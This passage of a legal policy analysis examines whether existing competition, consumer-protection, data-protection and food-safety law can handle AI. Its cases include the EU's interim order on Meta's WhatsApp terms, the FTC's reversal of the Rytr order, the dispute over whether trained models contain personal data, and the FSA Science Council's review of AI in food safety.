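The CMA opened an investigation into Hilton, IHG, Marriott and the data company CoStar two days before it published this analysis, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*. The CMA suspects the hotel chains of sharing sensitive information through CoStar's tool. Osborne Clarke cautions that the CMA had not yet decided whether there was enough evidence to accuse anyone. In the EU, Stephenson Harwood found several investigations into algorithmic pricing under way but no infringement decisions.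 Apart from the poster case, which involved an ordinary deal between two sellers, British and EU law on algorithmic collusion remains untested.

### Rival AI assistants on WhatsApp

The rules on dominance were tested more quickly. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business interface, which companies use to connect their systems to the app. The new terms banned other companies' general-purpose AI assistants. People who used ChatGPT inside WhatsApp would be left with Meta's own assistant.

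Italy's competition authority acted first. It was already investigating how Meta had built its assistant into WhatsApp, and in November it extended the case to Meta's new terms. On 24 December it ordered Meta to suspend the terms in Italy (Italian Competition Authority, *A576*, 2025). The order came ten weeks after Meta introduced the terms and three weeks before they were due to take full effect.

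The European Commission opened its own case in December 2025. In March 2026 Meta let rival assistants back in for a fee, and in May it offered them a free month, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. The Commission was not satisfied. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore the old free access within five working days. In the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), it reasoned in three steps:

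1. WhatsApp has "at first sight" dominated consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023.
2. Meta appears to have abused that position by closing an interface it had built for other companies and previously opened to them. The fee was in practice equivalent to the ban.
3. Smaller assistants might lose their chance to challenge the large ones before the Commission could finish its investigation.

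Italy had closed its own investigation the day before because the Commission had extended its case to include the country (Armellini, 2026, *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*).

Meta has a serious counterargument, since a dominant company doesn't normally have to give its rivals free use of something it charges others for. European businesses pay to use the interface, and Meta complained that OpenAI and other very large firms would now get it for nothing. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, quotes Meta as calling the order "regulatory overreach". The Commission answers that Meta had itself provided the access free of charge, and withdrew it from competitors to its own assistant. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said that the fee was too high for competitors to sustain. She gave no details at the time,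 so it was hard for outsiders to judge her claim.

The Commission published the full decision in October 2026. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them. The order lasts until the Commission makes a final decision, or until June 2029 if that comes first. Slaughter and May, the law firm that represents Meta, reports that the company appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026.

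The Commission kept the 2024 promise to act early, at least by its own standards. It had used this emergency power only once before under the current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* explains that a court suspended an earlier order in the 2001 IMS Health case, and that this probably discouraged the Commission from trying again for nearly two decades. A similar setback in Meta's appeal could make the Commission reluctant again.

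Nobody has yet established a breach, so the judgment that the law on dominance is enough remains untested. Still, the case is some of the better evidence that an old prohibition can protect competition in a new AI market before it is lost. The prohibition worked partly because Meta's power comes from a messaging app that regulators already understood. It would be harder to show that a company dominates AI assistants, where the products change every few months and customers can often switch. The case also provides little evidence about two of the other risks in the joint statement: the control of chips and data, and the partnerships between large firms and AI developers.

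### What counts as deception

The FTC has had the most success with companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. In September 2024 it announced Operation AI Comply, a set of actions against five companies. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* notes that three of the actions were about deceptive business opportunities, which FTC staff described as "oldies". In those three cases, AI was mostly a new way to sell a familiar kind of scheme.

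Another of the five was DoNotPay, which had advertised its service as a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. In April 2025, under new leadership, the FTC brought a similar case against Workado. The company had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that it was 53% accurate in a test. Workado also settled.

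Like the SEC's settlements over false claims about AI, these were easy cases for existing law. The FTC only has to compare what a company promised with what it could support, and doesn't need to know how the model works. Commissioners from both parties have accepted this use of the law.

The fifth case, against the writing service Rytr, was harder because the FTC did not accuse the company of misleading its own customers. Rytr's subscribers could generate various kinds of text, including product reviews. The FTC alleged that the tool's reviews included specific details the user had never supplied, and that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. According to Broadband Breakfast, the FTC concluded that the review feature's "likely only use" was to help people post fake reviews.

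In December 2024 the FTC approved an order that banned Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews. The FTC argued that Rytr gave its users the means to deceive others. It also argued that offering the tool was unfair in itself, because the tool could flood the market with false reviews and had little or no legitimate use.

A year later, on 22 December 2025, the FTC set the order aside. The statute had not changed, and the FTC cited no new facts about Rytr. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the first FTC action to carry out the AI Action Plan, in which the White House had told the agency to look for old orders that burdened AI innovation. Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from the original case, was now chairman. He and the only other commissioner voted for the reversal.

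The FTC rejected both theories in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. It said a supplier can be responsible for its customers' deception in three situations: it writes the misleading material itself, its product is inherently deceptive, or it knows or should know that the customer will use the product to break the law. The FTC found that the complaint against Rytr fitted none of them. The complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review, and it acknowledged that a customer might use the tool to draft an honest one. The FTC also rejected the unfairness theory because, in its view, the complaint showed no likely injury and ignored the tool's benefits.

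The later commissioners have the better argument about evidence. Finding a few false reviews online and tracing them to Rytr's users would have made the original case much stronger, and the FTC settled without doing so. But the commissioners also quoted Ferguson's comparison of Rytr to a maker of pencils or typewriters, which is weaker. If a customer types in only the name of a shampoo and gets back a detailed personal story about how it cured somebody's dandruff, the company has supplied the false part, which a pencil maker doesn't do.

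The broad wording of Section 5 let the FTC bring a case against Rytr's AI writing tool, a type of product that hardly existed a few years earlier. It also let the agency decide, a year later, that the tool had never been illegal. The FTC promised the same day to keep pursuing companies that use AI to break the law or deceive people about what their AI can do, so the reversal does not affect cases like DoNotPay. It leaves much more doubt about when a company is responsible for what its customers do with a tool that can write almost anything. Rytr agreed to the ban in 2024 and to its removal in 2025, so no judge has ruled on either reading of Section 5.

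## Was data protection law enough?

To win its case against Rytr, the FTC would have had to show that the writing tool was likely to deceive or injure someone. Data protection law applies earlier, as soon as an organisation collects, stores or otherwise handles information about an identifiable person. The main EU statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The UK kept its own version after Brexit.

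Several GDPR duties are hard to apply to AI:

- *A lawful basis.* An organisation needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. AI developers can't ask everyone mentioned on the web for consent, so they usually rely on "legitimate interests". This ground has a three-step test. The company must have a real and lawful interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.
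- *Accuracy.* Organisations must keep personal data accurate, and people can have false data about them corrected.
- *Erasure.* People can have their data deleted in some circumstances, for example if the company had no right to use it.
- *Limits on automated decisions.* A company generally may not leave a decision with serious effects, such as refusing a loan, entirely to a machine. The UK relaxed this rule in February 2026.

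The ICO told AI developers in April 2023 that these duties apply even to information from public sources. In December 2024 it concluded that legitimate interests was the only ground available for training generative AI on data scraped from the web. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, agreed that companies can sometimes use this ground. In its February 2026 statement *Digital Omnibus*, the EDPB reported that it and the EU institutions' own data protection supervisor saw no need for a specific GDPR provision on AI and legitimate interests. Their judgment that existing law was enough is unusually firm, because they were turning down a new rule that the European Commission had offered.

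### Does a trained model contain personal data?

A company that trains a model on web pages is clearly using personal data while it holds copies of the pages. After training, it can delete the copies and keep only the model, which consists of billions of numbers called parameters. If those numbers contain personal data, every bank or hospital that runs the model has duties towards the people the data is about. If they don't, the duties apply only to the training data, what users type and the model's answers.

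In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024), Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that large language models contain no personal data. Five months later, in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, the EDPB rejected that as a general rule and disagreed with the commissioner at almost every step.

Hamburg begins with how a model handles text. Software cuts each sentence into small pieces called tokens and turns them into numbers. "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller has lied) becomes eight tokens, among them "Mü", "ller" and "ogen", none of which is about a person. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to capture which tokens tend to follow which. Hamburg argues that the model has therefore learned a pattern of the German language and no longer holds a statement about a person.

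The EDPB replies that information can relate to a person even when only a machine can read it, and that training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. The EDPB's argument is stronger. A letter about Mia Müller saved on a laptop is stored as ones and zeros, none of which is about her, but the laptop can still display the letter. Hamburg partly anticipates this point by noting that a key can fully restore an encrypted text, whereas nothing can restore a model's complete training data. That is true, but a model could reproduce a sentence about Mia Müller without restoring the rest of its training data.

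Hamburg also relies on rulings by the EU's highest court, which has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data. Each of these points to a particular person or to something of theirs. Hamburg thinks a model's parameters do not, and that it therefore doesn't matter how easily someone could extract a name from them. The EDPB reads the legal definition, which covers "any information" relating to a person, more broadly. It asks whether anyone could obtain the information by means they are reasonably likely to use. The court had not ruled on a language model when either authority wrote.

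Even on the EDPB's question, Hamburg thinks the answer is usually no. The law disregards methods of identification that are illegal or take disproportionate effort. Extracting training data takes expertise and may be a crime in Germany, and a chatbot can produce a true statement about somebody by chance. Hamburg discusses an experiment in which the queries cost only $200, but objects that this figure leaves out the researchers' time and the nine terabytes of data they needed to confirm that the model had memorised the text.

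This is a reasonable objection to treating every plausible sentence as a stored fact. But the researchers needed nine terabytes because they wanted scientific proof, while a stalker who extracts a phone number can check it by ringing. The EDPB adds that people sometimes obtain personal data from a model by accident.

Other experts also disagree about whether language models contain personal data. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) argue in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that most such models memorise some training data, which typically brings the models themselves under data protection law. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), says that models can reproduce personal information word for word. Denmark's authority took the same position as Hamburg's in 2023 and compared a model to a statistical report. The law firm VISCHER takes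 a middle position in *Language models with and without personal data*. It thinks a model contains only the few personal details it memorised because they appeared often in the training data, and that users reach these details through their prompts. On that view, a model may hold personal data about a famous politician but none about the politician's neighbour.

The EDPB told authorities to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model qualifies only if the chance of getting a person's data out of it is insignificant for everyone whose data went into it. If the training data mentions 100 million people and the model has memorised something about one in 100,000 of them, it holds data on 1,000 people and is not anonymous. The company must also document its case, and tests against known attacks are evidence only about those attacks. This standard will probably be hard to meet for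 a general-purpose model trained on much of the web.

| Question | Hamburg | EDPB |
|---|---|---|
| Do people's rights extend to the model? | No, only to what goes in and what comes out | They can, if the model is not anonymous |
| Must a deployer check how the provider trained the model? | No, violations in training are the provider's responsibility | Yes, in more detail where the risks are higher |
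| What happens if the training was unlawful? | Deployers can lawfully use the model | An authority may order deletion of the data or even the model, but using a truly anonymous model can be lawful |

National authorities have to take the EDPB's opinion seriously, so it carries more weight than Hamburg's discussion paper, but it doesn't bind the courts. Data protection law clearly applies to training and to a chatbot's answers. Whether it applies to the trained model itself varies from model to model, and an authority could need months of technical work to find out.

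### Can anyone correct a false statement inside a model?

The Austrian campaign group noyb has brought two complaints that test the duty of accuracy. In April 2024 it complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block it, which would also have blocked other information about the person. In March 2025 noyb complained on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had described as the murderer of two of his children. The story was invented, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

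The Austrian authority passed the first complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its EU base, and the Irish authority was still working on it when noyb filed the second. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the murder story. Noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

A bank can correct a wrong birthday by changing one field in its records, but a language model has no such field. The provider can filter the answers, but a filter may miss an unusually worded question. It can have the chatbot look facts up, which helps only if they are available somewhere. It can retrain the model, which is expensive, or try to make it "unlearn" specific information. The Hamburg authority warns that nobody can adjust particular parameters without risking the performance of the whole model. The EDPB suggests that providers let people report memorised data, with instructions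 for reproducing it, so that engineers can test unlearning techniques.

The murder story is an even harder case because it was probably never in the training data, so there was no false record to erase. The model seems to have combined some true details with a kind of crime report that appeared many times in that data.

Under Hamburg's reading, the accuracy principle doesn't apply to the model, but people can demand correction of what the chatbot says about them. This is quite practical, because a company can work towards such corrections and it was the chatbot's answer that harmed the man. But many companies may build products on the same model. If OpenAI filters ChatGPT, the man is not protected from another company's chatbot that uses the same model without the filter, and he may not know that chatbot exists. The duty of accuracy applies to chatbots, but nobody has yet shown that it is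 enough.

### Italy's case against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline in Italy. OpenAI had no EU base, so any national authority could act against it. In *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, the lawyer Wery (2023) criticised the order as hasty and thinly reasoned, and thought it missed the fundamental questions about AI and the GDPR.

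Still, the order got results, and few regulators have changed a major AI product so quickly under any law. OpenAI restored the service at the end of April, after it told people more about how it used their data, let them object to its use in training and added an age check.

The fine came much later, in December 2024, when the Garante announced that OpenAI must pay €15 million. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024), the Garante's main findings were that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had not been transparent enough with users. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach or set up a system to check users' ages.

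The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court considered only one of OpenAI's ten objections, the one about jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in one EU country deals mainly with that country's authority. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, almost nine months before the date of the Garante's decision. The court held that the Garante should then have handed its whole case to the Irish authority, including breaches from before the recognition.

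The court didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, and ADVANT Nctm presumes that the Irish authority will now take up the allegations. Three years after the block, the most prominent case about a chatbot's legal basis had tested only which regulator was in charge. PPC Land's *How Europe’s AI privacy rules are being gamed* treats this as a structural weakness in European enforcement. The one-stop shop has a good argument behind it, since without it OpenAI could face more than two dozen investigations of the same model, with different results. But under this ruling a company can change its regulator by opening an office during an investigation, and the new regulator then has to catch up.

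Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the enforcement record in its subtitle, "One Fine, Zero Survivors". That leaves out the €5 million fine that Italy's Garante imposed in 2025 on Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika. In July 2026 the Garante also fined Character Technologies, which lets users chat with invented characters, €158,000. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, the regulator found inadequate privacy information, a late risk assessment, a late appointment of an EU representative, and weak protection for children. Companies need such a representative when they have no EU base, which may explain why Italy could decide this case itself.

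The Character.AI fine is decent evidence that existing law can deal with a chatbot company that neglects its paperwork, but much weaker evidence about whether a company may train a model on data from people who have never used its product.

In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne, Germany, refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. In a fast-track ruling, it accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, partly because users could object beforehand. The ruling supports the regulators' claim that existing law already offers a workable legal basis. However, Meta could notify its users and give them an objection form, whereas a company that scrapes the web usually has no contact with the people whose data it takes.

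### The Grok investigations

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to turn ordinary photographs of women, and some of children, into sexualised images. In February the ICO opened formal investigations into X's European company and xAI, the developer of Grok. The Irish authority opened an inquiry into X the same month.

Whether the law applies is much easier to decide here than in the dispute between Hamburg and the EDPB. The uploaded photograph and the altered image both show an identifiable person, so nobody has to work out what the model's parameters contain. The altered image is false, but false information about a person is still personal data. It is hard to imagine a legitimate interest that outweighs the woman's interests. The authorities can also fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

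It is less clear that the law protects her in time. X restricted the feature in mid-January, before either authority had opened a formal investigation. It was under pressure from several governments and from Ofcom, which was already investigating X under the Online Safety Act, so the restriction owed little to data protection law. A fine a year or two later does little for a woman whose colleagues have already seen the picture. The British government went beyond data protection law in February, when it brought into force a criminal offence of creating intimate images of adults without their consent.

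The Irish authority had moved faster on an earlier complaint about Grok. In August 2024 it went to court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot, and X agreed within days to suspend the practice. The agreement didn't settle whether the training was lawful, and in April 2025 the authority opened an inquiry into X's training of Grok. Opening an inquiry doesn't establish a breach or a remedy, so the judgment that existing law is enough remains untested on Grok.

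### Britain relaxes its rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits companies from leaving a seriously consequential decision entirely to a machine, unless the automated decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or explicitly agreed to by the person affected. In December 2023 the EU's highest court interpreted this rule broadly in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. The ruling clearly supported the claim that existing law applies to new scoring systems.

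The UK took a different course in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Since 5 February 2026, British companies have generally been able to automate such decisions. They must tell people about the decision, let them contest it, and let them ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

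Suppose an employer gets 2,000 applications for a job. Software rejects 1,900 of them, and a recruiter spends an hour approving the rejections, or about two seconds on each. The old prohibition did not cover decisions made by a human, and the employer may say that the recruiter made these. But two seconds is too short for a meaningful review, so the employer was probably breaking the law unless an exception applied. Under the new Act, it can admit that the software decides, as long as it provides the safeguards.

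Something like this seems to have been common. The ICO examined recruitment and published its findings in March 2026. Reed Smith's *ICO’s AI code of practice on the horizon* reports that many organisations claimed to have human review, but that it was often inconsistent or superficial. Applicants therefore didn't know a machine had effectively rejected them.

The British prohibition was strict, but the ICO's findings suggest that many employers were not complying with it. The new version might even help a rejected applicant more, if employers tell people about automated decisions. But she would still have to object, and most people who don't get a job apply for another one instead. An employer could also keep presenting superficial approval as a human decision to avoid the safeguards, which apply only when nobody has been meaningfully involved.

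The ICO consulted on draft guidance about the new rules from 31 March to 29 May 2026. The draft describes the provisions as "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026) explains that regulations in force since 12 May require the ICO to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Such a code has more force than ordinary guidance because courts must take it into account where it is relevant, but it can't add duties that Parliament left out. The ICO was still preparing the code in mid-August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026).

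The ICO also promised the government it would produce separate guidance on AI agents, and said its work in 2026/27 would give businesses more certainty about how data protection law applies to AI. It had been telling companies since 2023 that the law applied. By 2026 ministers evidently thought companies needed more than guidance to comply with it.

### The EU's proposal for an AI legal basis

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding Article 88c to the GDPR to confirm that companies may use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package whose separate AI part delays some of the AI Act.

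National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seemed likely to reject it. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reports that they explicitly opposed the article in April 2026. Their May draft deleted it, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). But on 21 October they agreed on a negotiating position that restores the idea as Article 88bis, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position as a whole. The European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, so the GDPR has not changed yet.

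The governments did drop two larger changes. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they kept the existing definition of personal data. Their first draft had also left Article 22 unchanged, which EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

Supporters say the new article would remove doubt. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus* that AI providers already rely on legitimate interests, but lawyers dispute whether they may. Noerr's *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* argues that an express provision would reduce this uncertainty, and that asking for consent barely works in practice. A small company that can't afford a long court case has good reason to want the answer in the statute.

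Noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the article would do far more than clarify the law. It would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, including the use of chats and posts from decades ago. The governments added references to the right to object and to companies' general duties, but noyb notes that these would apply anyway.

Noyb is right about those references, but its reading of the main provision may be too pessimistic. As Cornelißen and Rudl describe it, the article still relies on the ordinary GDPR ground of legitimate interests, which includes weighing the company's interest against people's rights. If that weighing remains, the article adds little to what the EDPB said in 2024. The article would probably still affect disputes, because companies would argue that legislators had already found AI development important enough to outweigh most objections.

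### Do looser rules count for or against the regulators?

The amendments to medical device law and state antitrust law gave regulators or plaintiffs something they had lacked. The British change and the EU proposal instead give companies more freedom, or at least more certainty. Neither closes a gap that the data protection authorities had said did not exist.

This supports the regulators' view that existing law applies to AI. Companies had no reason to lobby for relief from a rule that didn't apply to them, and Parliament had no reason to relax a prohibition on automated decisions that constrained nobody.

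The proposed Article 88bis counts somewhat against the broader claim that existing law was enough. The ICO and the EDPB have presented data protection law as protecting people while leaving room for innovation, but legislators have become less convinced that it leaves that room. The EDPB said that companies may rely on legitimate interests in some cases. That is accurate, but it doesn't much help a company decide whether its own case qualifies before spending millions on training. If the EU adopts Article 88bis, it will have decided that the regulators' explanation did not provide enough certainty, even if their reading of the law was correct.

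Looser rules don't show that the old protections failed. Legislators may relax a rule because it worked and companies disliked the cost of complying. Better evidence comes from what happened under the old rules, such as the superficial reviews in British recruitment and the fine that Italy lost on jurisdiction. Both are enforcement problems, and neither the British Act's new rules on automated decisions nor Article 88bis would make a breach easier to detect or a cross-border case faster to decide.

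## Is food law enough?

Food law is clearer than data protection law about who is responsible for a harm, because it holds the business that sells the food responsible, whatever equipment or advice that business used. The claim that existing law covers AI therefore looks promising in the food sector.

Britain's main food law is the Food Safety Act 1990. The Food Standards Agency (FSA) is the regulator for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, but it does little day-to-day enforcement. According to the law firm Walker Morris, local authorities in England inspect most food businesses, while the FSA advises ministers, supervises the local authorities and has a specialist role in abattoirs and meat plants.

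In *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Food Safety and Authenticity* (2025), the FSA Science Council found no evidence "at present" that AI requires new food safety regulation. The Council is a committee of independent experts that advises the FSA.

The FSA Science Council limited this finding to currently known AI tools and made it conditional on humans remaining accountable for food safety and the FSA staying alert to new risks. The Council also wrote that nobody could yet foresee where food businesses might use AI agents to assure safety, so a finding limited to known tools can hardly apply to them.

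### A workshop on four hypothetical cases

The Science Council combined published research with a one-day workshop in London on 9 June 2025. The 43 participants came from food businesses, regulators, certification bodies, universities and technology companies. They discussed four hypothetical uses of AI:

- A manufacturer uses AI to assess the safety and labelling of a new product.
- A food producer uses AI to compile the records that auditors need to certify it.
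- An abattoir tool examines images of animals and carcasses for signs of disease.
- Software at a port checks the health certificates, invoices and packing lists of imported food.

Each participant discussed two of the cases for 75 minutes each. The organisers promised that nobody would be quoted by name and invited everyone to write in afterwards with the three issues they thought most important.

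The port discussion shows that this method can reveal problems an official might not think of after reading only the sales material. Software that reads documents quickly could give officers more time to open containers. But participants pointed out that it would need training on handwritten and multilingual paperwork, and updates whenever the rules changed. They also worried that a language model might invent discrepancies, and that some users would avoid the tool while others tried to game it.

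The workshop was less suited to finding out whether the law is adequate. In its briefing for participants, the FSA Science Council asked about accuracy, training data and validation. It mentioned in the introduction that regulation might need to evolve, but its questions about the four cases did not cover whether food law was enough. The Science Council nevertheless reported a "broad consensus" that food law was enough.

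The FSA Science Council lists 42 workshop participants, including people from Nestlé, Aldi, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud. Fifteen belonged to the FSA, the Science Council or its secretariat. The list includes no consumer group or local authority, although local authority officers would have to detect and prove most breaches. The workshop therefore provides little evidence about whether regulators can enforce the law.

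The larger problem is that the FSA Science Council had little experience to draw on. Most of the applications had been tried only in pilots or controlled trials, and the Council acknowledged that it had limited evidence from use at industrial scale. A technology that few businesses use is unlikely to have produced evidence that the law is failing, so the Council's finding is mostly a forecast.

The forecast is reasonable. Food businesses have long relied on thermometers, metal detectors and laboratory tests, and food law requires them to produce safe food but doesn't specify every instrument they must use. A business that introduces AI has to verify that its safety process still works, as it would after any significant change. But the Science Council also cited a 2023 review by Qian and colleagues that named the lack of clear legal frameworks as a barrier to using AI in food safety.

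### The due diligence defence

In the UK, a business can be guilty of selling unsafe food even if the prosecutor does not prove that it was careless. But the Food Safety Act gives the business a defence if it "took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence" to avoid the offence. The business has to prove that it more likely than not did so, and usually relies on records such as temperature logs, supplier checks, staff training and a written plan for controlling hazards.

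The Science Council feared that AI could undermine this defence if people could not explain, audit or challenge its outputs. For example, a ready-meal company might ask a language model whether a new sauce needs an allergen warning, and the model might wrongly answer no. A food technologist who made the same mistake could tell the court which ingredient lists she read and how she reached her conclusion. The company may have only the model's answer, which could be different the next time somebody asks. The company would then struggle to show that relying on that answer was a reasonable precaution.

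This wouldn't be a failure of the law, because the court would convict the company and other companies would have a reason to check their models' output.

Consumers have more to fear from a defence that succeeds when it shouldn't. Workshop participants warned that weaker businesses might use AI to write convincing risk assessments. A detailed safety plan used to be some evidence that someone at the factory had thought about the hazards, because writing one took work. A chatbot can now write one in a minute, even if nobody at the factory has thought about the hazards. If inspectors and courts continue to treat such documents as signs of care, careless businesses will find it easier to escape liability.

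It is also possible that nobody will be liable, because a food business might prove its defence and the company that supplied the AI might have committed no offence. The Science Council quoted the Law Commission's 2025 warning that autonomous AI could create such "liability gaps". Food law already allows some of these gaps, since a careful business can sell contaminated food without anyone being at fault, but AI could make them more common.

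### Who answers for a missed carcass?

The abattoir case is a good test of the defence because the tool's errors are easy to count. The workshop briefing used two measures, *recall* (the share of diseased carcasses the tool finds) and *precision* (the share of its alarms that are correct). According to the briefing, such tools would probably do about as well as human inspectors under controlled conditions, but have trouble with changes in lighting, the way carcasses hang and rare diseases.

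In a hypothetical abattoir, 1,000 carcasses a year show signs of disease. Twenty of them have a rare infection that was missing from the tool's training images.

| | Common conditions found (of 980) | Rare infections found (of 20) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 951 | 0 | 95.1% |
| Human inspectors | 931 | 19 | 95.0% |

The tool has slightly better recall than the inspectors, but it misses every case of the rare infection. If the abattoir processes 100,000 carcasses a year, a trial on 5,000 of them would include only about one with the rare infection, so even a fairly large trial could miss the weakness, as with the bank's chatbot.

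If one of the 20 carcasses gets through and people who eat the meat fall ill, the abattoir is responsible because it sold the meat. Paul Armstrong, a director at Walker Morris, told the trade magazine New Food that a food business whose AI system gets something wrong "can't point to that system provider". A contract may let the abattoir recover money from the supplier, but it doesn't transfer the abattoir's duties under food law.

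The FSA Science Council described good practice in some detail, which gives an idea of what the abattoir would need to show:

- The supplier and the abattoir validated the tool on real data, ideally from the abattoir's own line, and the abattoir knew the tool's limitations.
- A named and competent person was responsible for the safety check.
- Staff kept checking the tool's performance and validated it again as conditions or the model changed.
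- The logs distinguished what the tool concluded from what a human decided.

An abattoir would have a fair chance of proving its defence if it had these records and its staff also looked at the carcasses, but probably not if it had cut its inspection staff after reading "95% recall" in a brochure.

The Science Council wanted every safety-critical decision to be explainable, which may be more than the defence requires. A human inspector who overlooks an abscess usually can't explain why. The court has to judge the abattoir's precautions, not the cause of a single mistake, but the abattoir still needs to explain why it trusted the tool.

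The supplier could face prosecution too. The Food Safety Act allows a prosecutor to charge another person whose "act or default" caused the offence. This provision might cover a supplier that released an update without testing it, but it would be harder to apply to one that had warned the abattoir about rare infections.

Responsibility is less clear if the tool assists the official inspection. Meat inspectors and official veterinarians traditionally examine carcasses, and in England and Wales they work for the FSA or on its behalf. If they come to depend on the tool, the regulator becomes its deployer. Participants worried about this "automation creep", in which inspectors gradually hand over responsibility and lose their skills. The abattoir would still be responsible for the meat, but it would point out that the official inspection had passed the carcass. The due diligence defence sets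 no standard for the FSA's own use of AI. The port case raises the same problem, because officials check the documents. The principle that food businesses remain accountable is therefore only a partial answer in two of the four cases.

### What the FSA did next

In six recommendations, the FSA Science Council asked the FSA to publish guidance for food businesses on using AI responsibly, monitor how they use it, and promote better data. It also asked the FSA to support testing standards and an industry code of practice, work with other regulators, and push for research on how people in food businesses behave when working with AI. The guidance was to include minimum expectations for performance and clear criteria for human oversight, which an abattoir's managers would find much more useful than a general assurance that the law applies.

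The FSA's published response to the six recommendations is one sentence long. Pierce (2026), in *Annual science update to the FSA Board*, wrote in September that the agency had "considered" all six in its continuing work on AI. That is weaker than accepting them. The update mentions no AI guidance for food businesses and gives no figures on how well those businesses' AI tools perform. Three months earlier, the FSA's new chief scientific adviser had said that the agency should track and report its responses to the Science Council (Young (2026), in *Annual Science Update from FSA’s Chief Scientific Adviser*), and the September update does little of that for these recommendations.

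The FSA has reported more about its own use of AI. In February 2026 it described using AI to classify hazards, extract data for local authorities and model risks, according to the minutes of the Food Data Transparency Partnership's *Eco Working Group* (2026). This experience may help the FSA understand the technology it regulates, but it doesn't give abattoirs guidance on how to test a camera.

Trade negotiations may have slowed the FSA down. The UK is negotiating an agreement to align its food safety rules with the EU's. Pettifer (2025) wrote in the December *Chief Executive's Report to the Board* that the FSA had paused work that might increase divergence from EU law, with exceptions such as immediate risks to public health. Guidance on validating an AI tool would not obviously create divergence, so the pause is only a partial excuse. The agreement could also weaken an assumption behind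 the Science Council's finding. The Council wanted the FSA to be ready to act if gaps emerged, but the FSA may have less freedom to fill them once the UK has to follow EU rules.

Ministers may also rewrite food law for other reasons, and that would not count against the Science Council's finding. In July 2026 the public health minister asked the FSA for proposals on using AI to target inspections and on regulating large food businesses nationally. Walker Morris thinks these reforms would require significant changes to the 1990 Act, or even its repeal.

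New Food cites an official survey in which 29% of UK businesses, and 49% of those with at least 250 employees, were using AI in June 2026. In a separate survey, only 5% of businesses that used AI had a formal written policy on it. These figures cover the wider economy, so the food industry may differ. But a food business with no AI policy would probably find it hard to prove due diligence. The Science Council's description of AI as mostly in pilots may also soon be out of date.

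The judgment that food law is enough has not yet been tested. The legal argument that food law applies to food businesses is strong, but the Science Council's evidence can't show that businesses will take adequate precautions or that local authorities will notice when they don't.

### Food advice from chatbots

The Science Council studied AI that food businesses use. It did not examine chatbots that give the public recipes or advice on allergens and foraging. Readers could easily assume it had, because it says existing regulations can cover known AI systems "in the food system".

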